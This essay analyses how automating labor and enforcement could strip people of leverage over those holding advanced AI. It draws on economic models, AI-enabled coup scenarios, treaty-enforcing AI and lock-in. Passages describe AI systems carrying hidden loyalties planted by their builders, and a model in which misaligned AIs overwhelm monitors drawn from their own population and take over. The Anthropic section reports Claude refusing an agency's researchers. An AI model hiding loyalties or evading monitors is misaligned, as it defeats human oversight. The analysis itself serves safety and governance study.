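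The comparison with oil states can't show how bad things would get, because every oil state still needs people. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and must raise the rest elsewhere, and Equatorial Guinea's president needs guards. Drago and Laine infer that AI would be worse than oil, since it never runs out and could also replace officials and soldiers. But AI, unlike oil, might make medicine and teaching cheaper, so people could live better than Equatorial Guinea's poor while having no more influence over their rulers.

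### Wages can hold up while leverage falls

Pay can be a misleading sign of whether people have lost leverage. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, an adviser to Anthropic, asks what people would earn if computing power kept growing and AI could do all valuable work given enough of it. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design and the arts.

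He proves that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did some essential task, the rest of the economy would grow while that task stood still, and its price would rise until using computers for it paid off. From then on, a worker whose skills AI also supplies earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is the extra output from one more unit of computing, and CEU, the worker's compute-equivalent units, is the computing AI would need to do the most demanding work that worker can do. If one unit adds $2 of output and AI needs 25 units to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper earns $50 an hour. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the formula gives, since otherwise it would pay to automate them.

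As computing grows, leverage falls even though this wage does not. Suppose the whole workforce is worth 100 units of computing, and each unit produces 1 unit of output.

| Computing in use | Total output | Total wages | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 1,900 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

No one's pay falls between the first row and the last. Yet by the third row, a holder who feared only a strike would refuse any demand that cost it more than 5 percent of its output. If computing doubled every year, the economy would reach the third row in a little over four years. For comparison, Restrepo, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, says that if half of us stopped working today, "the economy would collapse."

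Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI. Matthew Barnett is less hopeful in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula for the whole economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, in which L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is now the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds:

wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ

AI that can do any job has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose labor's share of income is a = 0.6 and capital's is b = 0.3. If AI makes the labor supply ten times as large and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 40 percent of their old level. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall only to about 79 percent, because land and other resources in fixed supply don't grow. Technology would have to improve by about 26 percent to cancel the remaining loss.

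Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, until it approaches physical limits. After that, people would compete for land and energy with machines that may cost less to run than a person costs to feed. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

Restrepo and Barnett reach different conclusions mainly because Restrepo assumes that doubling computing and labor doubles output, so land and minerals never limit it. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question that assumption. They also doubt that workers would gain from further automation, since Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over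 the most expert part of a job, and very rich AI owners might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

People will keep earning decent wages only under certain assumptions. Computing power might stay scarce, as the argument from comparative advantage assumes. Technology might keep improving faster than land and energy run short. Customers might insist on human athletes or therapists, or the law might reserve some jobs for people. Or AI might never learn some tasks. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. If the share instead falls sharply and then levels off, wages drop but later recover. Of these assumptions, only the last, that AI never learns some tasks, would give people much leverage, and only if those tasks are essential. Human footballers,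 like the barbers in Smith's example, could be well paid and still have no leverage over an AI company.

The same research helps explain when the loss would be gradual and when it would be sudden. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly if computing power limits automation, and abruptly if AI's abilities do. In the first case, AI can already do a job but there are too few chips, so each new shipment replaces a few more people. In the second, there are plenty of chips but no system can do the job, so pay holds up until one can, and then falls at once. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with different limits for different tasks. They add that replacing people may take a long time even when AI can technically do their jobs, citing an estimate that in many vision tasks people would remain cheaper than AI for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

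### Office work and physical work

An AI that can do a programmer's work can be deployed in thousands of offices within weeks, but each robot that can do a plumber's work has to be manufactured. Drago and Laine therefore expect office staff at large companies to be replaced first, and capable robots to arrive after AGI. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, summarized in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, fit this order. Programmers, customer service staff and data entry workers are among the most exposed, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders are hardly exposed at all.

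The order in which jobs will be automated is not certain. The same essay cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who argue that a job is a bundle of tasks and that complex jobs are harder to automate completely. An office manager whose AI writes the reports still has to calm angry clients. A warehouse picker does fewer different things, so one good machine might replace her entirely, even if the machine arrives later.

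If office work is automated first, the people with the strongest motive to resist will often be those who have just lost the power to strike. Laid-off analysts have time and education, but their former employers no longer need them. Electricians and truck drivers can still shut down a data centre by striking, but their pay may be rising, so they may see no reason to. Advocates would have to bring these groups together before many displaced office workers retrained as electricians, because that would make each electrician easier to replace.

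The date will also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger tradition of employment protection, may absorb the shock better than the United States. That could keep Europeans employed longer, but it would give them little leverage over an American company whose AI does not depend on them. To influence such a company, Europeans would need something it wants, such as access to their market or machines for making chips.

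### What the 2026 numbers can show

If work is automated gradually, there are at least signs of it along the way. If companies stop hiring juniors before they fire anyone, as Drago and Laine predict, the first signs should appear among young workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention early signs, from a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that AI is affecting entry-level workers more than others. In May 2026, Free Systems still saw hardly any evidence in national figures that AI was causing job losses. The possible exception was recent graduates, whose unemployment rate was slightly above the rate for all workers.

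Even the recent weakness in the job market for young workers may have little to do with AI. Recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the overall rate in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, probably because so many more people had earned degrees. Figures for young workers are also a poor measure of leverage, because companies can usually do without new recruits more easily than other employees.

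Surveys of companies can miss a loss of leverage. In the one that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment so far, but a company that has cut nobody may still have become able to manage with fewer people. Counting the firms that use AI would not measure leverage any better. The count would include firms that have replaced their staff with AI agents, but also firms that have given agents to all their staff and may depend on those workers as much as ever.

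Layoffs look like firmer evidence, but their link to AI rests on the companies' own explanations. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. They also cite more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half of the cases. An executive may prefer crediting AI to admitting that the company hired too many people, and layoff totals leave out everyone hired in the same period. Jedlička observes, though, that what people believe caused the layoffs may matter more for politics than the true cause.

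Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share rose towards the share Norway gets from oil, or the 75 percent Saudi Arabia does, governments would depend less on taxing their citizens' earnings. However, tax data arrive late, and the share can also change because a government changes its tax rates for reasons unrelated to automation.

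Hiring, pay and tax receipts would give little warning of a sudden loss of leverage. If automation is limited by what AI can do, all three could look normal until the month a new system appears. The public could track a gradual loss themselves, but to foresee a sudden one they would have to rely on inspectors or on those who control advanced AI, who see unreleased systems first.

### Would the backlash come in time?

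Gradual automation gives people warning, but acting on it is hard because no particular year stands out as the time to act. Each round of job cuts harms a minority, and the majority who keep their jobs may benefit from cheaper goods. Unions lose members and bargaining power. Someone who proposes a general strike in the third year will be told that conditions are not yet bad enough, and by the eighth a strike may no longer hurt anyone with the power to meet the strikers' demands.

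Before a sudden loss of leverage, by contrast, workers can organize easily but have little motivation to. Unions still have their members, and a strike would do great damage. But nobody has lost a job yet, so union leaders must ask members to give up wages over a forecast that many experts dispute. Those who control the AI may already have seen the new system work, and they only need to wait for workers to lose their leverage.

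*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) predicts that Americans will make concrete demands for punitive policies on AI, which it calls a real backlash, when unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. The essay argues that Americans were anxious about AI but that no such backlash had begun. In an April poll, no more than 1 percent of them named AI as the country's most important issue, and state bills about AI and work were modest. The essay describes the two-point threshold as arbitrary. It bases the threshold on estimates that one extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and Donald Trump would have lost the 2024 election with a two-point swing against him.

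Some people seem unwilling to wait that long. Residents forced developers to cancel data centres in early 2026, although the essay attributes much of that to ordinary dislike of building nearby. Jedlička argues that expecting powerful AI can itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and points to strikes and hunger strikes that have already taken place. These protests involved far fewer people than a national election does, so the essay could still be right about most voters.

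If it is right, the backlash to gradual automation could come while people still have leverage. When unemployment has risen by two points, nearly everyone who had a job still has one, and a general strike would cost almost as much as before. Anger also reaches well beyond the people who lose their jobs. The essay cites research finding that voters judge the economy partly by how people like them are doing, so a parent whose daughter cannot find a first job may vote differently even while his own job is safe.

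If the loss were sudden, the same two points would come with or after the fall in leverage. People could still vote, but a new law might take years, and those who control the AI would already be able to manage without people's labor. An election could then restrain them only if officials, police and courts still acted on the result.

Unemployment might also not rise even if many people stop working, because the official rate counts only those who are looking for a job. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited in the essay, economists expected unemployment of about 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 if AI advanced rapidly. That one-point difference is half of the essay's threshold. In the rapid scenario, they also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall much more, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from roughly 45 to 65 percent. Millions of people could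 therefore give up on finding work without setting off the predicted backlash.

An angry public might also use its leverage on demands that don't settle what AI should ultimately serve. The essay expects calls for moratoria on AI in some industries, heavy taxes, and rules requiring workers' consent to automation. Those who control advanced AI might accept a generous tax to calm the country and still decide for themselves what AI should serve. The unemployed would then have used up the available leverage without securing a value-deliberation commitment.

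The essay argues that AI companies should concentrate on measuring job losses instead of designing a new social contract before the public has organized. It claims that lasting settlements come from bargaining between groups with power, as when strikes and popular movements pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal, or when wartime mobilization led to Britain's welfare state. But those groups had power because factories needed workers and the British army needed soldiers. The examples support waiting for the public to organize only if the public will still have something to withhold by then.

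Under the essay's other proposal, which fits that danger better, companies would commit now to share profits or compensate workers if measured unemployment passed a certain level. A law requiring a public deliberation on AI's values would need a better trigger than unemployment, which might rise too late or hardly at all. It could use the share of adults in work, or how long power stations, ports and data centres can run without their staff. The second measures leverage more directly, and regulators could test it with drills instead of waiting for a strike.

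## Automated enforcement and the power to refuse

People who can no longer stop the economy by refusing to work may still be able to make a fight costly for an AI holder. In Mohseni's model this is γ, the cost of conflict, and much of it depends on people who carry weapons or serve court orders. A judge can order a company to hand over its computers, but if it refuses, police officers have to go and take them. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks its promises if soldiers refuse to fire on them. Automated enforcement would weaken this leverage.

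### Why rulers need obedience

No ruler can police a country alone. The philosopher David Hume observed in the 1740s that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards. An order to clear a square passes through generals, captains, drivers and the soldiers in the square, and any of them can refuse it, delay it or carry it out badly. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on the crowds one day and joined them the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week.

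Soldiers, like other suppliers, have leverage only when the ruler cannot replace them, so a single refusal is rarely enough. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the armies stationed near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, sent his soldiers in under other officers, and brought more troops from distant provinces.

This leverage can outlast the value of labor because it does not depend on what people produce. A government funded by taxes on automated factories doesn't need factory workers, but if it needs 200,000 police officers to keep order, it has to keep them loyal. Other people benefit from the officers' leverage only if the officers sympathize with them, and rulers often recruit officers who are unlikely to. In Bahrain, where the royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, the security forces are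 largely Sunni and include many foreigners. They stayed loyal during the protests of 2011.

A very rich holder could also buy loyalty. Suppose a country had 50 million workers before automation and has 500,000 soldiers and police. Paying each of them ten times the old average wage would cost only a tenth of the old wage bill.

### Evidence on defections, armies and cameras

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers are more reluctant to attack a peaceful crowd that may include their neighbors. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security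 forces changed sides.

The comparison probably overstates how much defections cause success, since soldiers also desert governments they can see are about to fall. Organizers may also choose peaceful methods more often where the government is already weak. The advantage has also shrunk. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth's explanations included smaller crowds and governments that had learned to repress more cleverly.

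Governments have needed far more soldiers in some periods than in others. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage measured the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply huge numbers of men. They shrank in the late twentieth, when governments could deliver explosives precisely from far away. The study found little evidence that the French Revolution, a common explanation for the mass army, was the turning point.

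Mass armies also seem to have helped ordinary people win concessions. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers twenty countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the mass wars of the twentieth century. They attribute this mainly to ideas of fairness, not to fear of disloyal soldiers. People thought the rich should give up wealth if others were giving up their lives. Democracy spread to dozens of countries in the decades when the great powers' armies shrank, so people evidently don't lose their political say just because governments need fewer soldiers. But those governments still needed workers, taxpayers and police.

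The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matched nearly three million government contracts with reports of local unrest. After unrest, local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI. To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues compared places in good weather, when people protest more. Good weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Winning the contracts also helped companies improve their AI and develop more software, for commercial customers as well as the government.

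The cameras in that study did not replace the police, but they probably helped officers identify people or frightened people into staying at home. News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a heavily censored country. Still, the study suggests that AI can reduce the number of officers a government needs long before it replaces them all, because when people stay at home, no officer has to decide whether to obey an order to stop them.

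### How AI could remove the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, coups have needed many people to help, or at least not to resist. The paper describes three ways this could change. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, which others would then buy and trust. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone who might stop them.

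The argument is about what could happen if AI became able to do this work, and Davidson and colleagues do not show that any current system can. Looking further ahead in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that states have fallen to rebellion either because essential supporters took part or stood aside, or because rebels were strong enough to defeat loyal supporters. If AI systems that share the regime's goals do all the critical work, nobody is left to stand aside. Rebels would then have to overpower the regime, which would be very unlikely if it had far greater resources.

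A crackdown is harder to stop by refusal when it needs fewer people. If it fails when any one of 100 units refuses, and each unit independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If machines reduce the number of units to 10, that chance rises to about 82 percent, and higher still if the ruler picks the 10 most loyal. Real units are not independent, since soldiers who see others refuse may do the same, which makes large forces even harder to rely on when discontent is widespread.

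Copies of one AI model, by contrast, would tend to behave alike, so the people who train the model would decide for all of them whether to refuse an order. This uniformity could also preserve the power to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree that AI will follow the law and will not help anyone seize power. They also want inspectors to look for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no small group controls most of it. An army of machines that all refused illegal orders could be a stronger check than an army of frightened conscripts. But its commander might be able to have the machines retrained, and would have a strong reason to do so before giving an illegal order.

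### Weapons and surveillance in late 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

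About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The talks took place under a convention that has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a ban, including the states that would give up the most by agreeing to one. Weapons with some autonomous functions have already raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. They differ in how much they do without a person, and people still build, transport and repair them.

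The United States plans to buy many more. The Trump administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A Senate committee's bill offered $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. In mid-November, after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, the budget and the annual defense bill were both still uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Limits on these weapons were also unsettled. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. But the Senate had not passed its defense bill, which War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim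 Its Oversight* says Democrats blocked in July to protest the war with Iran.

Surveillance is further along, because software can already search video and text for particular people. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for terrorists or missing children. The act does not cover military or national security uses. In the United States, a dispute between a company and its customer has brought the question of what AI may do for the government to court.

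### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's models were in use on classified American networks by 2024. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, gives a timeline of what followed. During contract talks with the Department of Defense, Anthropic asked that its Claude models not be used in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's AI too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and the department did so under two laws.

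Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

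Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority held that the law does not require a supplier to mean harm, so a reasonable fear of refusal was enough. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

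A company that refuses to supply a model is like an officer who refuses an order, and the government's response is like what happened to Xu. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems. One supplier's refusal protects the public only if the other suppliers also refuse. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also rested on their current unreliability, so it would weaken as AI improved, while its objection to surveillance would not.

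The dispute also shows that a state can still constrain a company that holds advanced AI. In June the Department of Commerce barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the department lifted the rule eighteen days later. For a company, γ remains high. Citizens have less protection against a government that controls such AI, because the officials who would have to act against the government are part of it.

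### Machines that hold the stronger party to its word

AI that frees a ruler from needing others' consent might also hold him to an agreement with them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem, because the AI would keep enforcing the terms even after one group had grown strong enough to ignore the others.

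Their broader claim is that, once AI can do everything people can, institutions could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. Whole AI minds could store the goals in far more detail than a written constitution. Keeping copies in many places would protect against accidents, and the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI whenever a system in daily use might have drifted. The institution could also resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, which is close to what advocates want from a value-deliberation commitment.

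Majority voting among copies of an AI system protects against random drift, but not against sabotage by whoever trained the system. If three copies each misjudge a case 1 percent of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong in only 0.03 percent of cases. But if a builder has hidden the same loyalty in every copy, they will all be wrong together, however many vote.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines how two great powers could be held to a deal made before either knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. The one that gains a decisive advantage will get 10,000, and the other will fall to 1. Suppose each side values every tenfold increase equally. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, so both would much prefer 5,000 each. Both prefer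 equal shares unless one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent. At 95 percent, the stronger side would need about 6,300 to agree.

The example depends on that attitude to risk. A holder for whom twice the resources were always worth twice as much would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and gain nothing from sharing. Unlike a rival great power, the public usually has no chance of winning the whole prize, so it has to bargain with whatever leverage it has left.

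Forethought considers several ways to enforce such a deal:

- **Balanced growth.** The powers grow in step and punish small violations, much as nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections. This works if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.
- **Self-commitment devices.** Each side installs AI that punishes violations automatically, including violations by its own side, even when the penalty would no longer benefit anyone.
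- **A jointly built enforcer.** The powers create an impartial military force under AI that obeys only the treaty.
- **Merging.** They combine some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that each depends on the other.

Forethought also considers a fixed term with renegotiation at the end, modeled on the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which allowed a review after 30 years. That would let both sides correct mistakes, but the stronger side would dictate the new terms. Advocates who wanted to review a commitment on AI's values would have the same problem.

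### Trusting an enforcer before it is too late

People can best insist on such devices while they still have leverage, but that period may end before AI is dependable enough for engineers to build them well. An AI able to enforce a treaty against a powerful army could probably also replace much of that army. Finnveden and colleagues add that developing AI stable enough for the purpose could take time even after AI matches people at every task. By then strikes would have little effect.

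Advocates could ask sooner for a simpler AI system that only checks whether a company has changed its model's goals, or whether the promised assembly has met, and reports to human judges who impose the penalty. Such a system could be tested now by staging violations and seeing whether it detects them. But it would depend on judges and police, so it would fail if the holder later automated enforcement. Advocates would then need the holder to accept a stronger device when it had less reason to.

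Each side would also have to check that the device it inspected is the one running. Forethought acknowledges that verifying what another party's self-commitment system really does could be very hard, and that some decisive technologies might be easy to build in secret. The Anthropic case shows why it matters who can alter a model later. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Everyone bound by a treaty enforcer would have the same worry about whoever could update it. The parties could require unanimous consent for updates, but then one of them could block the repair of a dangerous fault.

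A government that treats possible refusal by its software as a security risk is unlikely to install software designed to refuse it. It might do so if a rival accepted the same limits, so Forethought's proposal is more plausible between great powers than between those who control advanced AI and their own public.

Mohseni doubts that such binding institutions avoid the basic problem, because they "move the alignment question to the enforcer." If laws still bind a holder after people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the holder's own AI, which is a form of alignment.

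His model of monitoring shows how an enforcer can fail. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave people a share x_a of resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and use the extra to grow. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if

σq < x_a

With a penalty σ of 0.8 and a detection chance q of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.4, which exceeds the x_a of 0.2 and is enough to stop misaligned systems. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, each system that becomes misaligned leaves one fewer monitor. Once half are misaligned, the chance of detection has fallen to 0.25 and the expected penalty to 0.2. Beyond that point, the misaligned systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. People could do this as long as they can understand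 what they are monitoring.

Moving the question to the enforcer can still make it easier to answer. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI built for stability need not be smarter than people, or cheaper and faster than other AI, if the institution it serves is strong enough to keep rivals out. Its builders could spend years studying how it thinks, and parties who distrust one another could each examine it. A narrow task, such as checking that an assembly took place, also leaves less room for misjudgment than running a country.

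A jointly built enforcer needs more power than the parties it restrains, however, so whoever captured it would become the most powerful holder. Forethought thinks this might matter less for an AI than for a human world police force, because the parties could in principle make the AI's motives easy to check and hard to change. Nobody has done this for a powerful AI, and Forethought is only more hopeful than not that the deals would hold. Self-commitment devices don't need such power, which may make them safer, though a holder might evade one by building a second system without it.

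An enforcer can also receive conflicting orders. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is meant to stay in power and also to obey a population that comes to want it replaced. Unless its designers have said which duty comes first, it has to abandon one of them. An AI that protects a citizens' assembly would need to be told in advance whether the assembly may abolish it.

### If labor is automated before enforcement, or after it

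In Mohseni's model, an uncaring holder would concede at most 1 − θ + γ. Automating labor lowers 1 − θ, and automating enforcement lowers γ. The figures below are invented for illustration and expressed as fractions of the holder's full output.

| Situation | Value of cooperation (1 − θ) | Cost of conflict (γ) | Most the holder would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither automated | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
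| Labor automated, enforcement not | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Enforcement automated, labor not, strikes still work | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement automated, labor not, force breaks most strikes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Both automated | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If labor is automated before law enforcement and the military, strikes achieve little, but voters, judges and officials can still act. A parliament can tax an AI company or require a public deliberation on its AI's values, and police officers can choose to enforce those laws. Most people then depend on soldiers and officials whose interests may differ from theirs. The company can use its new wealth to pay them well or to develop machines that replace them. Advocates who still have the votes could try to prevent this replacement by limiting automated policing while human officers remain to enforce the limits.

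If enforcement is automated first, the holder still needs workers, so the table seems to favor them. But machines that can identify the organizers of a strike and break up a picket line may also force people back to work. If force recovers four fifths of the withheld work, as in the fourth row, the holder would concede only 0.15. How much force can recover depends on the kind of work. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that punishment can extract effort at tasks such as digging, but works badly where a worker must take care, because a resentful worker can do damage that is hard to trace. A coerced researcher, for example, can fail to mention a promising idea without a guard noticing.

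The workers who keep their leverage in that case do careful work that is hard to check and that AI cannot do. AI may reduce their number quickly, since much of that work happens in offices. AI could also monitor them more closely than any supervisor could. Automated enforcement would be harder to reverse than automated labor, because whoever controlled it could use it against anyone who tried. For advocates who want a say in AI's values, it is probably worse if people lose the power to refuse before they lose their jobs than the other way around.

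The two kinds of automation will probably overlap. Reading messages and watching video are office work, so AI can take over much of surveillance at about the same time as it takes over accounting. Armed machines must be manufactured, but a drone is much simpler than a robot that can repair a pipe. Governments might be able to watch everyone, and use force with far fewer people, while electricians and plumbers are still hard to replace. The electricians could shut down a data centre, but they would have to organize the strike without the government's AI reading their messages.

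## What a premature value commitment is and how much harm it could do

If AI takes over both work and enforcement, advocates have good reason to seek commitments about its values soon. But a commitment strong enough to bind a powerful company also binds the people who asked for it, and they may have asked for the wrong thing. A premature value commitment is a commitment about values that is hard to reverse and that people make before they understand it well enough. Many commitments are only hard to reverse or only poorly understood, and these usually do much less harm.

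### Poor understanding and no way back

In many countries the law stops children from signing long employment contracts, borrowing money, marrying or getting tattoos. Forethought, in its essay on early agreements about AI, explains that children may want these things without appreciating what they would give up. A child who insists on a terrible haircut understands that choice no better, but the decision isn't premature because hair grows back. An adult who gets a tattoo after thinking about it for five years isn't deciding prematurely either, because she understands the permanent choice she is making.

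A value commitment is premature when it is hard to undo and people don't yet understand the question it settles. A treaty that permanently fixed which beings have rights would be premature, because people still disagree about animals and have barely begun to think about AI systems. A treaty that permanently forbade anyone to build an AI for exterminating an ethnic group would also be hard to undo, but it would not be premature, because people already know enough to sign it. The principles that Americans helped Anthropic write for a chatbot were not premature either. The Americans could not have foreseen everything the principles implied, but the company could drop them from its next model.

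Later regret is a poor test of whether a commitment was premature. Someone whose house never burns down didn't need fire insurance, but buying it was still sensible. Forethought distinguishes this kind of bad luck from a mistake in the original reasoning, which a wiser or better-informed person would have avoided at the time. Any fair process will sometimes reach conclusions that the people who campaigned for it dislike, and that alone would not show that they were wrong to ask for it.

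Roughly, the harm to expect from a commitment is

chance of a mistake × harm per year × years until someone corrects it

Suppose further study would cut the chance of a mistake from 60 to 20 percent. Waiting for that study would divide the expected harm by three. Making the commitment easier to revise, so that a mistake lasted 5 years instead of 500, would divide it by a hundred. So unless a mistake does its damage at once, being able to revise a commitment can matter more than studying longer before making it.

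### How a short hold on power can become a long one

People have often corrected bad values eventually, if slowly. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this could stop. The result is usually called lock-in, meaning that values or power arrangements have become extremely hard to change. MacAskill prefers Finnveden and colleagues' definition, in which a feature of society locks in when the range of ways it could turn out in the long run becomes much smaller. This includes rulers who could change their society but never want to, and turning points after which much still changes. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different a thousand years later, but which country dominated could still affect everything that followed.

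MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles somewhere. Several things have kept it moving, and he thinks advanced technology could remove each of them:

- **Death.** Rulers die, and their successors want different things. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo and the police with himself.
- **New generations.** Children do not simply inherit their parents' values. People who can design the minds that come after them could choose those values, and a dictator whose citizens had been built to admire him would need no secret police.
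- **Changes of mind.** A believer might alter his own brain so that no evidence could ever shake his faith.
- **Rivals and surprises.** Conquest, competition and inventions have upset most old orders. A world government would have no rivals, and a civilization that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises.

Much of this is speculation about technology nobody has. MacAskill isn't certain it will arrive, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

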